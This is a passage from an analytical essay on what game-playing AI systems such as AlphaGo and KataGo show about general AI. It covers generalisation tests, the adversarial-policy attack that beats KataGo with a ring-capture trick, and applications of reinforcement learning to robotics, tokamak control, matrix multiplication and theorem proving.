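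Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. In Go, he writes, researchers put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and all of it proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale. He sees the same pattern in chess, speech recognition and computer vision. If he is right, AlphaZero's heavy use of computation is a strength, because it can play better as computation gets cheaper.

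The game-playing systems give Sutton's argument mixed support. AlphaGo Zero did better without human games, but AlphaStar relied on them, and KataGo learned faster with Go-specific features. His chess example is also mixed, because Deep Blue combined search with evaluation rules that people had written. Sutton could reply that human knowledge always helps in the short term, but he does not say how long that is, so it is hard to say what result would count against him.

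Changes in the price of computation have made these training runs look smaller. OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days come to about 6.7 × 10^22 operations. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 570 times as many, to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 language models, released in 2024. OpenAI's figure excludes the computation used to run the games and choose actions in them, but even tripling it would leave Meta's figure nearly 200 times as large. In 2019 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would pay for such training on ordinary problems. Companies have since paid for far more, so expense alone is now a weak argument that a method will stay confined to games.

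Sutton's argument does not refute the complaint about simulators. His speech and vision examples relied on large collections of recordings and images that people had already made. Researchers in those fields needed both computation and data from the world, and Moore's law makes only computation cheaper.

### How far a win should move a forecast

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that general AI is near, meaning within 20 years. Those are odds of 0.25 to 1. When a program wins at a game, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

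new odds = old odds × P(win if near) / P(win if far)

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a system with a simulator and millions of practice games had a 95% chance of winning at Go if general AI is near and an 85% chance if it is far. A win is then about 1.12 times as likely if general AI is near, so it raises the odds that general AI is near from 0.25 to 0.28, and the probability from 20% to only 22%.

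Now suppose that a program beating the best Go players after only 50,000 games, as in the survey, has a 40% chance of happening by some date if general AI is near and a 10% chance if it is far. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the probability that general AI is near rises from 20% to 50%. If the date passes without such a win, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.9, and the probability falls to about 14%. Someone who accepts these numbers should care more about the survey's Go question than about the match with Lee.

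Multiplying the odds by 1.12 again for each new game would also be a mistake, because someone who has already seen AlphaGo succeed should expect similar methods to win at other games with good simulators, whether general AI is near or far. Four separate updates would raise a probability of 20% to 28%. Later wins are new evidence only to the extent that they were in doubt, as they were for Dota 2 and StarCraft because of those games' hidden information and length.

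The surveys are consistent with small updates. Grace and colleagues also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by about 2061. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the equivalent date as 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The forecast date moved about a year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, a period that included AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, and then 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

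These surveys asked different groups of researchers and did not isolate the effect of any one result. AlphaGo beat Lee before the first survey, so the 2016 figure already included any effect of that match. The wording of the question seems to have mattered more than any win. In 2016, Grace and colleagues got a forecast of 45 years when they asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years when they asked about the full automation of every occupation, even though the second should come no later than the first.

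## Altered games and hostile opponents, 2017–2026

A program that wins at Go may have learned the game, or only how to handle the situations that kept coming up in training. How much the win should change a forecast depends partly on which it learned, and a match under the training conditions gives little evidence either way. Researchers have looked for better evidence by changing a game slightly to see how far the score falls, and by training opponents to steer a program into situations it has rarely met.

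### Small changes to Breakout

In Breakout, an Atari game, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at rows of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, one of the best deep reinforcement learning methods of the time, on the standard game. They then tested it, without further training, on versions that changed only the layout and left the ball and paddle working as before.

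The researchers worked at Vicarious, a Californian AI company, and compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network. The table gives average scores per game.

| Version | Change | A3C, image only | A3C, with objects labelled | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset paddle | The paddle sits a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Middle wall | A wall stands in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
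| Random target | The bricks reappear somewhere else after each hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Juggling | Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on the standard game. Kansky and colleagues do not report A3C's score on it, so how far A3C's score fell is unknown. A3C had also trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the number DQN trained on for *Frostbite*, and longer training might have helped. But a person who could play Breakout would hardly notice if the paddle were a few pixels higher.

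A3C learns which action to take for a given picture, so a new layout can make its habits useless. A Schema Network learns rules of cause and effect and plans with them. Each rule, or schema, is a list of conditions that together predict an event at the next moment, such as a reward when the ball touches a brick of a certain colour. The system predicts the event if all the conditions of at least one rule hold. Training looks for rules that make the following sum small:

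share of wrong predictions + C × total number of conditions

where C sets how strongly training favours short rules. The reward for a brick depends on its colour and not on the ball's speed, so a rule that mentions speed is longer than necessary. To play, the system finds the earliest reward it could reach and works backwards to the actions that lead there. Moving the paddle leaves the rules intact, so the system has nothing to relearn.

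In another test, hitting bricks of certain colours lost the player a point. The two systems trained with the colours mixed, then played with all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network mostly aimed at the good side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C favoured neither side and averaged 1.6 with labelled objects and −3.8 without.

These results are better evidence about A3C than about the promise of Schema Networks. The researchers gave the Schema Network a list of objects and their parts, which a vision system would otherwise have to extract from the screen. The games also had no chance events and no uncertainty about where objects were. A3C still did badly when given the same information, so poor vision does not explain its failure.

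### New levels of the same game

At OpenAI, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured the problem more systematically in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They built CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically unlimited. The researchers used PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, to train networks on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested the networks on new levels. All the networks trained for 256 million steps, so only the variety of levels differed.

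| Training levels | Simple network: training levels completed | Simple network: new levels completed | Deeper network: training levels completed | Deeper network: new levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

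After training on 100 levels, both networks completed almost all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. Even the two-thirds figure may overstate what they had learned, because many levels are easy. In a later version of CoinRun, a network trained without seeing the screen still earned half the maximum score.

The gap nearly closed at 4,000 levels for the deeper network and at 16,000 for the simple one. In a maze game, the gap was still 12 points at 16,000 mazes and disappeared only at about 128,000. A network trained on 500 levels did better on new ones if the researchers covered random patches of the screen during training, or sometimes replaced its chosen action with a random one. The number of levels needed therefore depends on the training method as well as the game.

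*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Networks again did much better on the levels they had trained on than on new ones, and in some games it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a later competition at the NeurIPS conference that was based on Procgen.

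In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on a fixed sequence of levels, in which finishing one level led to the next and any failure ended the game. This is roughly how Atari games work. In most of the 16 games, the networks became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, almost nothing the networks had learned carried over. A high Atari score can therefore come from memorising one route through a game, although the experiment does not show how much DQN's or MuZero's scores depended on memorisation.

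AlphaGo's value network had the same problem when DeepMind trained it on human games, and DeepMind addressed it the same way, by generating many more examples. Self-play works a little like a level generator, since each game leads to different positions. David Wu's Go program KataGo also trains on boards from 7 × 7 to 19 × 19, so its network can play on all of them. But self-play generates only the positions that two copies of the program tend to reach, and an opponent who plays differently can lead the program into other positions.

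### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first posted in 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a network to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker learned in nearly the same way as KataGo, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query KataGo about any position but could not see the network's parameters. It trained first against older versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it began to win.

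The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, so the attacker could end the game while ahead on points. A hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely, and a small amount of search mostly stopped it.

The researchers then repeated the training against KataGo with that rule in place, and the new attacker found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. The attack goes as follows:

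1. The attacker places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones.
2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save it with a simple move, but rates it as safe and plays elsewhere.
3. The attacker fills the last liberties, captures the whole ring and wins the game.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wu suspects that the network judges a group by passing information along its stones and cannot detect when the information has gone all the way round a ring, so it counts the same liberties repeatedly. A ring with three liberties, counted three times, would seem to have nine, and a group with nine liberties is usually in no danger.

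More search helped KataGo, but not enough.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures could be off by more than ten points because so few games were played. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo surpasses the best human players when it searches about 128 positions per move, so it was far above human level in all but the first row. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The researchers also let KataGo search a billion positions in each of five board positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move every time.

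The attacker plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. It played over 2,300 games against the public on the Go website KGS and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It modelled its opponents as KataGo, which probably lost it some games, but the researchers doubt this made much difference.

These results form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary players beat the attacker. Elo ratings cannot describe such a cycle. Under the Elo formula, a 97.3% win rate implies a lead of about 620 points over KataGo, which would make the attacker far stronger than any person.

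People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot, the strongest then available on KGS. He won even when the bot started with nine handicap stones, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program, when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other players have since used the same method to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Many Go programs therefore share the weakness, and exploiting it does not require a precise sequence of moves.

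### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo with search. But after further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 47% of its games against the repaired network at 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this repair after KataGo had trained with it for longer, and tried two others. They wanted a program that would never lose through a mistake a person would avoid, and that would take a lot of computing power to attack.

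One of the researchers' own defences trained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This tested whether the convolutional design caused the vulnerability. The researchers trained the new network entirely from its own games and estimate that it plays at the level of top human players when it searches 32,768 positions per move.

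| Defence | Attack | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
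| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as though it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The forbidden moves are part of the input to KataGo's network, so it had the information needed to avoid the mistake. The attack became much weaker when KataGo searched more.

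With some search, each of the two defences trained against attacks stopped nearly all of the attacks it had seen in training. The separately trained attacker also made little progress against the nine-round defence once the defender searched 4,096 positions. But attacking still took much less computation than defending. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defender, and the ninth attacker used 26%.

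The transformer's failure shows that convolution is not the only cause, though a larger transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never need to build or attack such rings. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents. AlphaStar's league used a related idea and still left some weaknesses, so this may not solve the problem.

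### A missing concept or a very thorough search

One interpretation is that Go programs lack a concept that human players have. A beginner learns that a group dies when it runs out of liberties, and applies this to a ring as readily as to a line. KataGo's network seems to have learned something that matches this rule for ordinary groups but fails for rings. Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. When they changed a single stone to break a ring, a few parts of one layer responded strongly, and training on ring positions had changed the same parts.

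The strongest evidence is that the repairs carried over poorly. During the nine rounds, the attackers varied the size and location of the ring and the stones inside it. A player who understood why one ring was in danger would recognise the danger in the next, and people find these variants about equally easy to defend against. The program had to learn each one almost separately.

The other interpretation is that any player would show weaknesses after a search this thorough. The attacker trained for 2,223 GPU-days against a series of fixed KataGo versions and could partly predict their replies. No human player has faced such a test. A professional who forgot each game after it ended, and whose replies the opponent could partly predict, might well keep falling for the same trick. Go is also too complex for anyone to play perfectly, so some weakness was certain to exist.

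This explains why KataGo has weaknesses but not why they are so elementary. Someone who had played for a few months could have saved KataGo's ring, whereas we would expect a trap for a professional to be subtle. Pelrine also reproduced the attack using only some game records, and it worked on programs that the attacker had never trained against. I therefore think the missing concept better explains the ring attack. The thorough search explains why nobody had consistently exploited the weakness before, although players had used KataGo since 2019.

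KataGo does more than memorise positions, even though it is missing a concept. Almost every game of Go soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, and KataGo handles nearly all of them better than any person. More search can also partly make up for the missing concept. When it searched 500,000 positions instead of 1,600, KataGo found a good move in eight of ten positions that it had lost to an earlier attacker. Its skill is broad within Go but has gaps where self-play gave it little practice, and its win rate in ordinary games does not reveal them.

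### What the tests imply for AlphaGo

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders could not train an attacker against it or play it hundreds of times, as visitors did with OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot. The closest test used a copy of AlphaZero inside DeepMind. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and others trained an attacker that won 90% of games against this copy when the copy played without search, and 65% when the copy searched 800 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the copy's strength with search was between the world's top 300 and slightly above the best human. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, also has the ring weakness.

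AlphaGo probably had weaknesses that a determined attacker could have found, since its successors had them. It is less certain that it misjudged rings. It learned from human games and played positions out to the end during its search, which might sometimes have revealed that a ring was about to be captured. Its networks also received the number of liberties of each group, but KataGo's networks receive liberty counts too, and it was still vulnerable. Lee Sedol's win in game four exposed a single bad misjudgement.

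The altered games are weaker evidence about AlphaGo because A3C and the CoinRun networks chose actions without look-ahead, while AlphaGo searched with a simulator that contained the rules. If someone had changed a rule in that simulator, the search would have followed the new rule, but AlphaGo's networks would still have suggested moves and evaluated positions as if the old rules applied. The search might have corrected some of these errors, particularly near the end of a game. Testing this would have required running AlphaGo on the Go variants that Lake and colleagues proposed.

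## The same methods outside games, 2016–2026

A network that fails when a paddle moves up a few pixels is unlikely to be much use in a laboratory, and the engineers who applied these methods outside games did not expect otherwise. They trained new networks for each problem. They reused a learning algorithm, a kind of search, or software for running thousands of simulators at once. Their results are therefore little evidence of whether a trained system transfers, but they do test whether the methods work only on games.

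### A robot hand trained in simulation

OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand with PPO and Rapid, the algorithm and software behind OpenAI Five. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), the hand learned to turn a block to a requested position. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues then used the hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019).

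The network trained entirely in a physics simulator. Training ran for several months on 64 GPUs and about 29,000 processor cores, and gave the network roughly 13,000 years of experience. The network received rewards for moving the cube closer to the requested position, a further reward of 5 for reaching it, and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube.

Chelsea Finn had pointed out that simulators miss the details of touch. OpenAI improved its simulator, but did not expect to get those details exactly right. Instead it trained the network on many simulated hands and cubes that differed in size, friction, gravity and other properties, in the hope that the network would also cope with the real ones. The 2018 project had set the range of each property by hand. The 2019 project automated this:

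1. Training starts with a single version of the simulator, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. From time to time, the program sets one property to the edge of its current range, such as the largest cube allowed so far, and picks the other properties at random from theirs.
3. It averages the network's results over several such attempts. If the average is above an upper threshold, the range grows by one step. If it is below a lower threshold, the range shrinks.

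By the end of training, the simulated cubes measured between 4.9 and 6.6 centimetres, and gravity ranged from about 60% to 140% of its normal strength.

OpenAI tested the method on the easier block task, counting how many requested positions the hand reached in a row, up to 50.

| Training | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
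| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longer and larger training run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two networks were about equally good in simulation, but the second did five times as well on the real hand. A high score in a simulator can therefore be a poor guide to performance outside it. A network's performance on a real robot may also get worse over time. OpenAI's 2018 network averaged 18.8 positions when it was new, but only 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again, presumably because the setup had changed.

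The network also used its LSTM to adapt to the object it was holding. In simulation, the first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later turns, which settled at about four seconds each. When the researchers erased the network's memory partway through, it slowed down again.

On the real cube, an ordinary program called the Kociemba solver computed which faces to turn, and the network only carried out the turns. The hardest test required 26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 turns of the whole cube, for a total of 43 steps. With sensors inside the cube measuring the angles of its faces, the hand completed at least half the steps in six of ten attempts and all of them in two. With only cameras, it got halfway in two attempts and never finished.

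Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. The low rate also reflects how many steps the task had. If all 43 steps were equally difficult, a 20% chance of completing them all would mean about a 96% chance of success at each.

Gary Marcus called OpenAI's announcement misleading. According to Design News' *Rubik's Cube-solving robot hand sparks debate in the AI community*, his main objection was that the network had not learned to solve the puzzle, and he also criticised the 20% success rate. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed has the AI community at war* reports that Ilya Sutskever complained of "bad faith criticism", while Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but disliked the publicity. Marcus was right that "solving" the cube suggests more than the network did, but the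 paper states that the problem was sensing and control. In MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, said that rotating the parts of the cube is much harder than rotating a whole cube.

OpenAI later closed its robotics team. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the team had believed it "could go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning" (Oitzman 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*). In VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, Zaremba explains that robotics had been held back by a lack of data, while other fields had plenty. This supports the skeptics more than the 20% does, because OpenAI had a simulator, a score and a great deal of computing power, and still concluded it would make faster progress elsewhere.

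### Controlling a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research that uses magnets to hold a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles, away from its walls. Engineers usually design several controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and have to rework them for each new shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced these controllers with one neural network on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland.

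The network reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils on the tokamak, 10,000 times a second. One second of control involves half as many decisions as a whole game of Dota 2. A second network, the critic, predicts future reward. It can be large and slow because it runs only during training, while the controller must compute each action within 50 millionths of a second.

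DeepMind used maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, an algorithm that does not involve self-play or tree search, so AlphaGo's influence on the work was indirect. Degrave and colleagues cite a walking robot, high-altitude balloons and OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand as earlier successes of reinforcement learning.

Physicists have good equations for how magnets move a plasma, so a simulator was available. The training system ran 5,000 copies of it, usually for one to three days, and varied properties such as the plasma's electrical resistance. The researchers knew the simulator was unreliable in some conditions, so they added penalties that taught the controller to avoid those conditions. They also considered learning from records of past experiments, but doubted that the records were varied enough, especially for plasma shapes that nobody had tried.

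People had to design the score as well. It combined several goals, each rated from 0 to 1. A follow-up by Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, used this formula to combine ratings x with weights w:

Σ w x e^(αx) / Σ w e^(αx)

Suppose the current is rated 0.9 and the shape 0.3, with equal weights. If α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, 0.6. If α = −5, it gives 0.33, so the controller gains little from improving the current further while the shape is poor.

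The trained network ran on the real tokamak without further adjustment. In the basic test, the researchers wanted the current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the edge of the plasma within 2 centimetres. Typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. For harder shapes, the researchers trained separate networks with adjusted rewards. One of these kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 0.2 seconds.

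This result is much stronger evidence than the robot hand that a method trained in simulation can control a real machine, but it does not show that the task required reinforcement learning. Georgescu (2022), in *Machine learning helps control tokamak plasmas*, notes that traditional methods can also produce these plasma shapes, though less straightforwardly. A conventional controller also had to start each plasma before the network took over.

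Tracey and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the original project, acknowledged that hard-to-design rewards, persistent small errors and long training times had limited use of the method. Their changes improved the accuracy of the plasma shape by up to 65% in simulation and cut the time needed to learn new tasks by a factor of three or more. Part of the time saving came from starting with a controller trained on a similar task. This transferred a trained system, but only between similar plasma shapes on the same machine.

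Other groups have since used the approach. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that controllers trained with a different algorithm reached their targets on an American tokamak from the first attempt. A neural network can also replace the conventional controllers without reinforcement learning. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes precise shaping on TCV with such a network.

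### Matrix multiplication as a game

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices (square tables of numbers) in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The saving is somewhat similar to rewriting a² − b² as (a + b)(a − b), which reduces two multiplications to one. Strassen's method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so a program can apply it repeatedly to multiply large matrices. The number of multiplications for n × n matrices then grows as n^2.807 instead of n³.

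Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game. Their program, AlphaTensor, is based on AlphaZero. It starts with a three-dimensional grid of numbers that represents the matrix product. On each move, it chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the grid. When every number in the grid is zero, the chosen multiplications form a correct method, and the fewer there are, the better.

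This game has no opponent, but it suits AlphaZero's approach about as well as Go does. The program can work out the exact effect of any move and count the multiplications at the end.

AlphaTensor's best-known result was a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices using 47 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is applied twice. AlphaTensor's method works only in characteristic two, a kind of arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. In the same arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices from 98 to 96.

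The mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer quickly reduced 96 to 95 without a neural network. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022) explains their procedure. A "flip" turns one multiplication method into another with the same number of steps, and a "reduction" removes a step where possible. Their program makes random flips until it finds a reduction.

Kauers and Moosbauer had started from AlphaTensor's method. When their program started from the standard method, it got only as far as 97 multiplications. A year later, *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (2023) reported reaching 94 from the standard method on a single processor thread, while AlphaTensor had used a 64-core TPU. *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2025) then reached 93. A 5 × 5 method would need 91 or fewer to beat Strassen's on very large matrices, so these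 records are for one size of matrix and are not yet a general improvement.

AlphaTensor is good evidence that AlphaZero's method can produce new results outside board games. But the flip-graph results suggest that the problem did not require learning. Irpan had made a similar point about Atari, where ordinary search with access to the emulator did better than a learning program.

### Proofs that a computer can check

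AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, applies the approach to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks each step. The equivalent of a game position is a list of statements still to prove, and a move is one line of proof. For example, if the program uses induction to prove that a formula holds for every whole number, Lean replaces that statement with two new ones: that the formula holds for 0, and that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. The program succeeds when no statements remain.

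Lean thus provides an exact simulator and an exact score, but not practice problems. A theorem prover has no opponent that improves along with it, so it needs a supply of statements of suitable difficulty. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind used a version of its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on roughly 80 million formal problems. A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training, because it may still be a precise statement that the program can try to prove.

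AlphaProof can also train while it works on a hard problem. It generates many variants of the problem and practises on them before trying the original again. This can take days, but a mathematical problem doesn't change in the meantime.

In 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together scored at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

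*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later provers solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. Another prover, Aristotle, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. It has also formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, so such systems are no longer limited to contest questions.

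Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not that the formal statement means what the person who asked for it intended, or that it is worth proving. AlphaProof's successors still depend on people or other systems for those judgements.

### Cooling, video and chip layout

Data-centre cooling is the clearest example of using these methods without a ready-made simulator. In 2016 Google said that DeepMind's neural networks, trained on past sensor readings, had cut the energy one data centre used for cooling by up to 40%. In live trials at two commercial sites, Luo and colleagues (2022) reported savings of about 9% and 13% compared with the existing controllers. Their program was scored on metered energy use, and limits on temperature and equipment kept it from experimenting freely. Tracey and colleagues cite this work as an example of reinforcement learning in real use.

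DeepMind used MuZero itself for video compression. The program chose how strongly to compress each frame so that the whole video looked as good as possible within a size limit. The compression software served as the simulator because it could process the same video repeatedly. In place of an opponent, MuZero competed against its own earlier results on each video. In 2022 DeepMind reported that the method reduced the data needed for a sample of YouTube videos by 4% on average, at similar quality. The saving per video is small, but YouTube streams a very large number of videos.

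Chip layout is more contested. In 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a network trained by reinforcement learning could place the large blocks of a chip at least as well as human experts, in less than six hours. The network was trained on a quick estimate of layout quality, based on wire length and crowding, because a full evaluation of each layout takes much longer. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method in 2023 and found that older optimisation methods and commercial software usually did better. Google replied that the San Diego group had used too little computation and had not first trained the network on other chips.

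Google's second objection concerns the transfer of a trained system, since Mirhoseini and colleagues had claimed that training on earlier chips improves results on new ones. If they are right, the chip network is a better example of this than the plasma controllers. But the claim is hard to check because Google trained the network on its own chip designs, which outsiders do not have.

### Hassabis's line from Go to protein folding

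On the tenth anniversary of the match in Seoul, DeepMind's chief executive traced much of the company's later scientific work to AlphaGo. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the win convinced him the technology was ready for scientific problems. He also describes AlphaFold 2, AlphaProof, a program-writing system called AlphaEvolve, and an "AI co-scientist" that debates hypotheses.

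The link is strongest for AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. It is much weaker for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein and helped win him and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out by experiment, and it did not use self-play or search a tree of moves. DeepMind therefore succeeded without following Quanta Magazine's suggestion to turn protein folding into a game.

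AlphaFold 2 benefited from DeepMind's experience in training deep networks and, on Hassabis's account, from its confidence to take on a problem that had been open for 50 years. Researchers could also score its predictions clearly by comparing them with structures found by experiment. These connections are real, but they are between projects at one company, so AlphaFold 2's success is not evidence that AlphaGo's method works in biology.

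Hassabis credits AlphaEvolve with a new way to multiply matrices. He does not mention AlphaTensor, although its method was closer to AlphaZero's than AlphaEvolve's was. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to computer programs, and automatic tests score the results. Like AlphaGo, it uses a learned network to guide a search, but so do many other systems.

Hassabis also concedes part of the skeptics' case. He describes DeepMind's scientific models as "highly specialized" and thinks the hardest problems will need general systems. In an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026), he says the real world is "a lot harder than a game".

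### Whether success follows the simulator and the score

The table lists the cases roughly in order of how closely their simulators and scores resemble those of a board game.

| Case | Taken from the game work | Simulator | Automatic score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | AlphaZero's method | Exact | Exact | New records, some soon beaten by random search |
| AlphaProof | AlphaZero's learning and search | Exact | Exact | Silver-medal standard, with AlphaGeometry 2 |
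| Video compression | MuZero | Exact | Measured size and quality | About 4% less data |
| Chip layout | Reinforcement learning in general | Exact placement of blocks | Quick estimate of quality | Disputed |
| Plasma control | Reinforcement learning in general | Good approximation | Combination of goals chosen by people | Accurate control of a real tokamak |
| Robot hand | PPO and OpenAI Five's training software | Rough approximation, with random variation | Exact in simulation | 20% success on the hardest test |
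| Data-centre cooling | Reinforcement learning in general | None at the start, learned from records | Energy meter | Savings of about 9% and 13% in later trials |
| AlphaFold 2 | Neither self-play nor tree search | None | Comparison with known structures | Solved a 50-year-old problem |

Success was only loosely related to whether a problem had an exact simulator. The systems closest to AlphaZero worked on problems with exact rules, as the skeptics would have expected. But even with an exact simulator, the gain in video compression was small and the gain in chip layout was disputed. The plasma controller transferred well from an approximate simulator, probably because the physics of magnets and plasma is better understood than the physics of fingers on a plastic cube.

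The score seems harder to do without than the simulator. Every case in the table had some automatic measure of success, even where people had to decide how to combine several goals. None lacked both a simulator and an automatic score, the situation the skeptics considered typical of most work.

That gap may reflect both what the methods can do and which projects people attempt and publish. Researchers seldom publish failed applications, and OpenAI's account of why it left robotics is an exception. Suppose laboratories try these methods on 80 problems with a good simulator and 20 without one, and succeed at 10% of each. If they publish only the successes, readers will see eight with a simulator and two without. A simulator will seem to make success much more likely, even though it made no difference. The published cases can show that the methods work on some problems outside games, but not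 how often they fail or how much a simulator improves their chances.

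## Reinforcement learning on language models, 2017–2026

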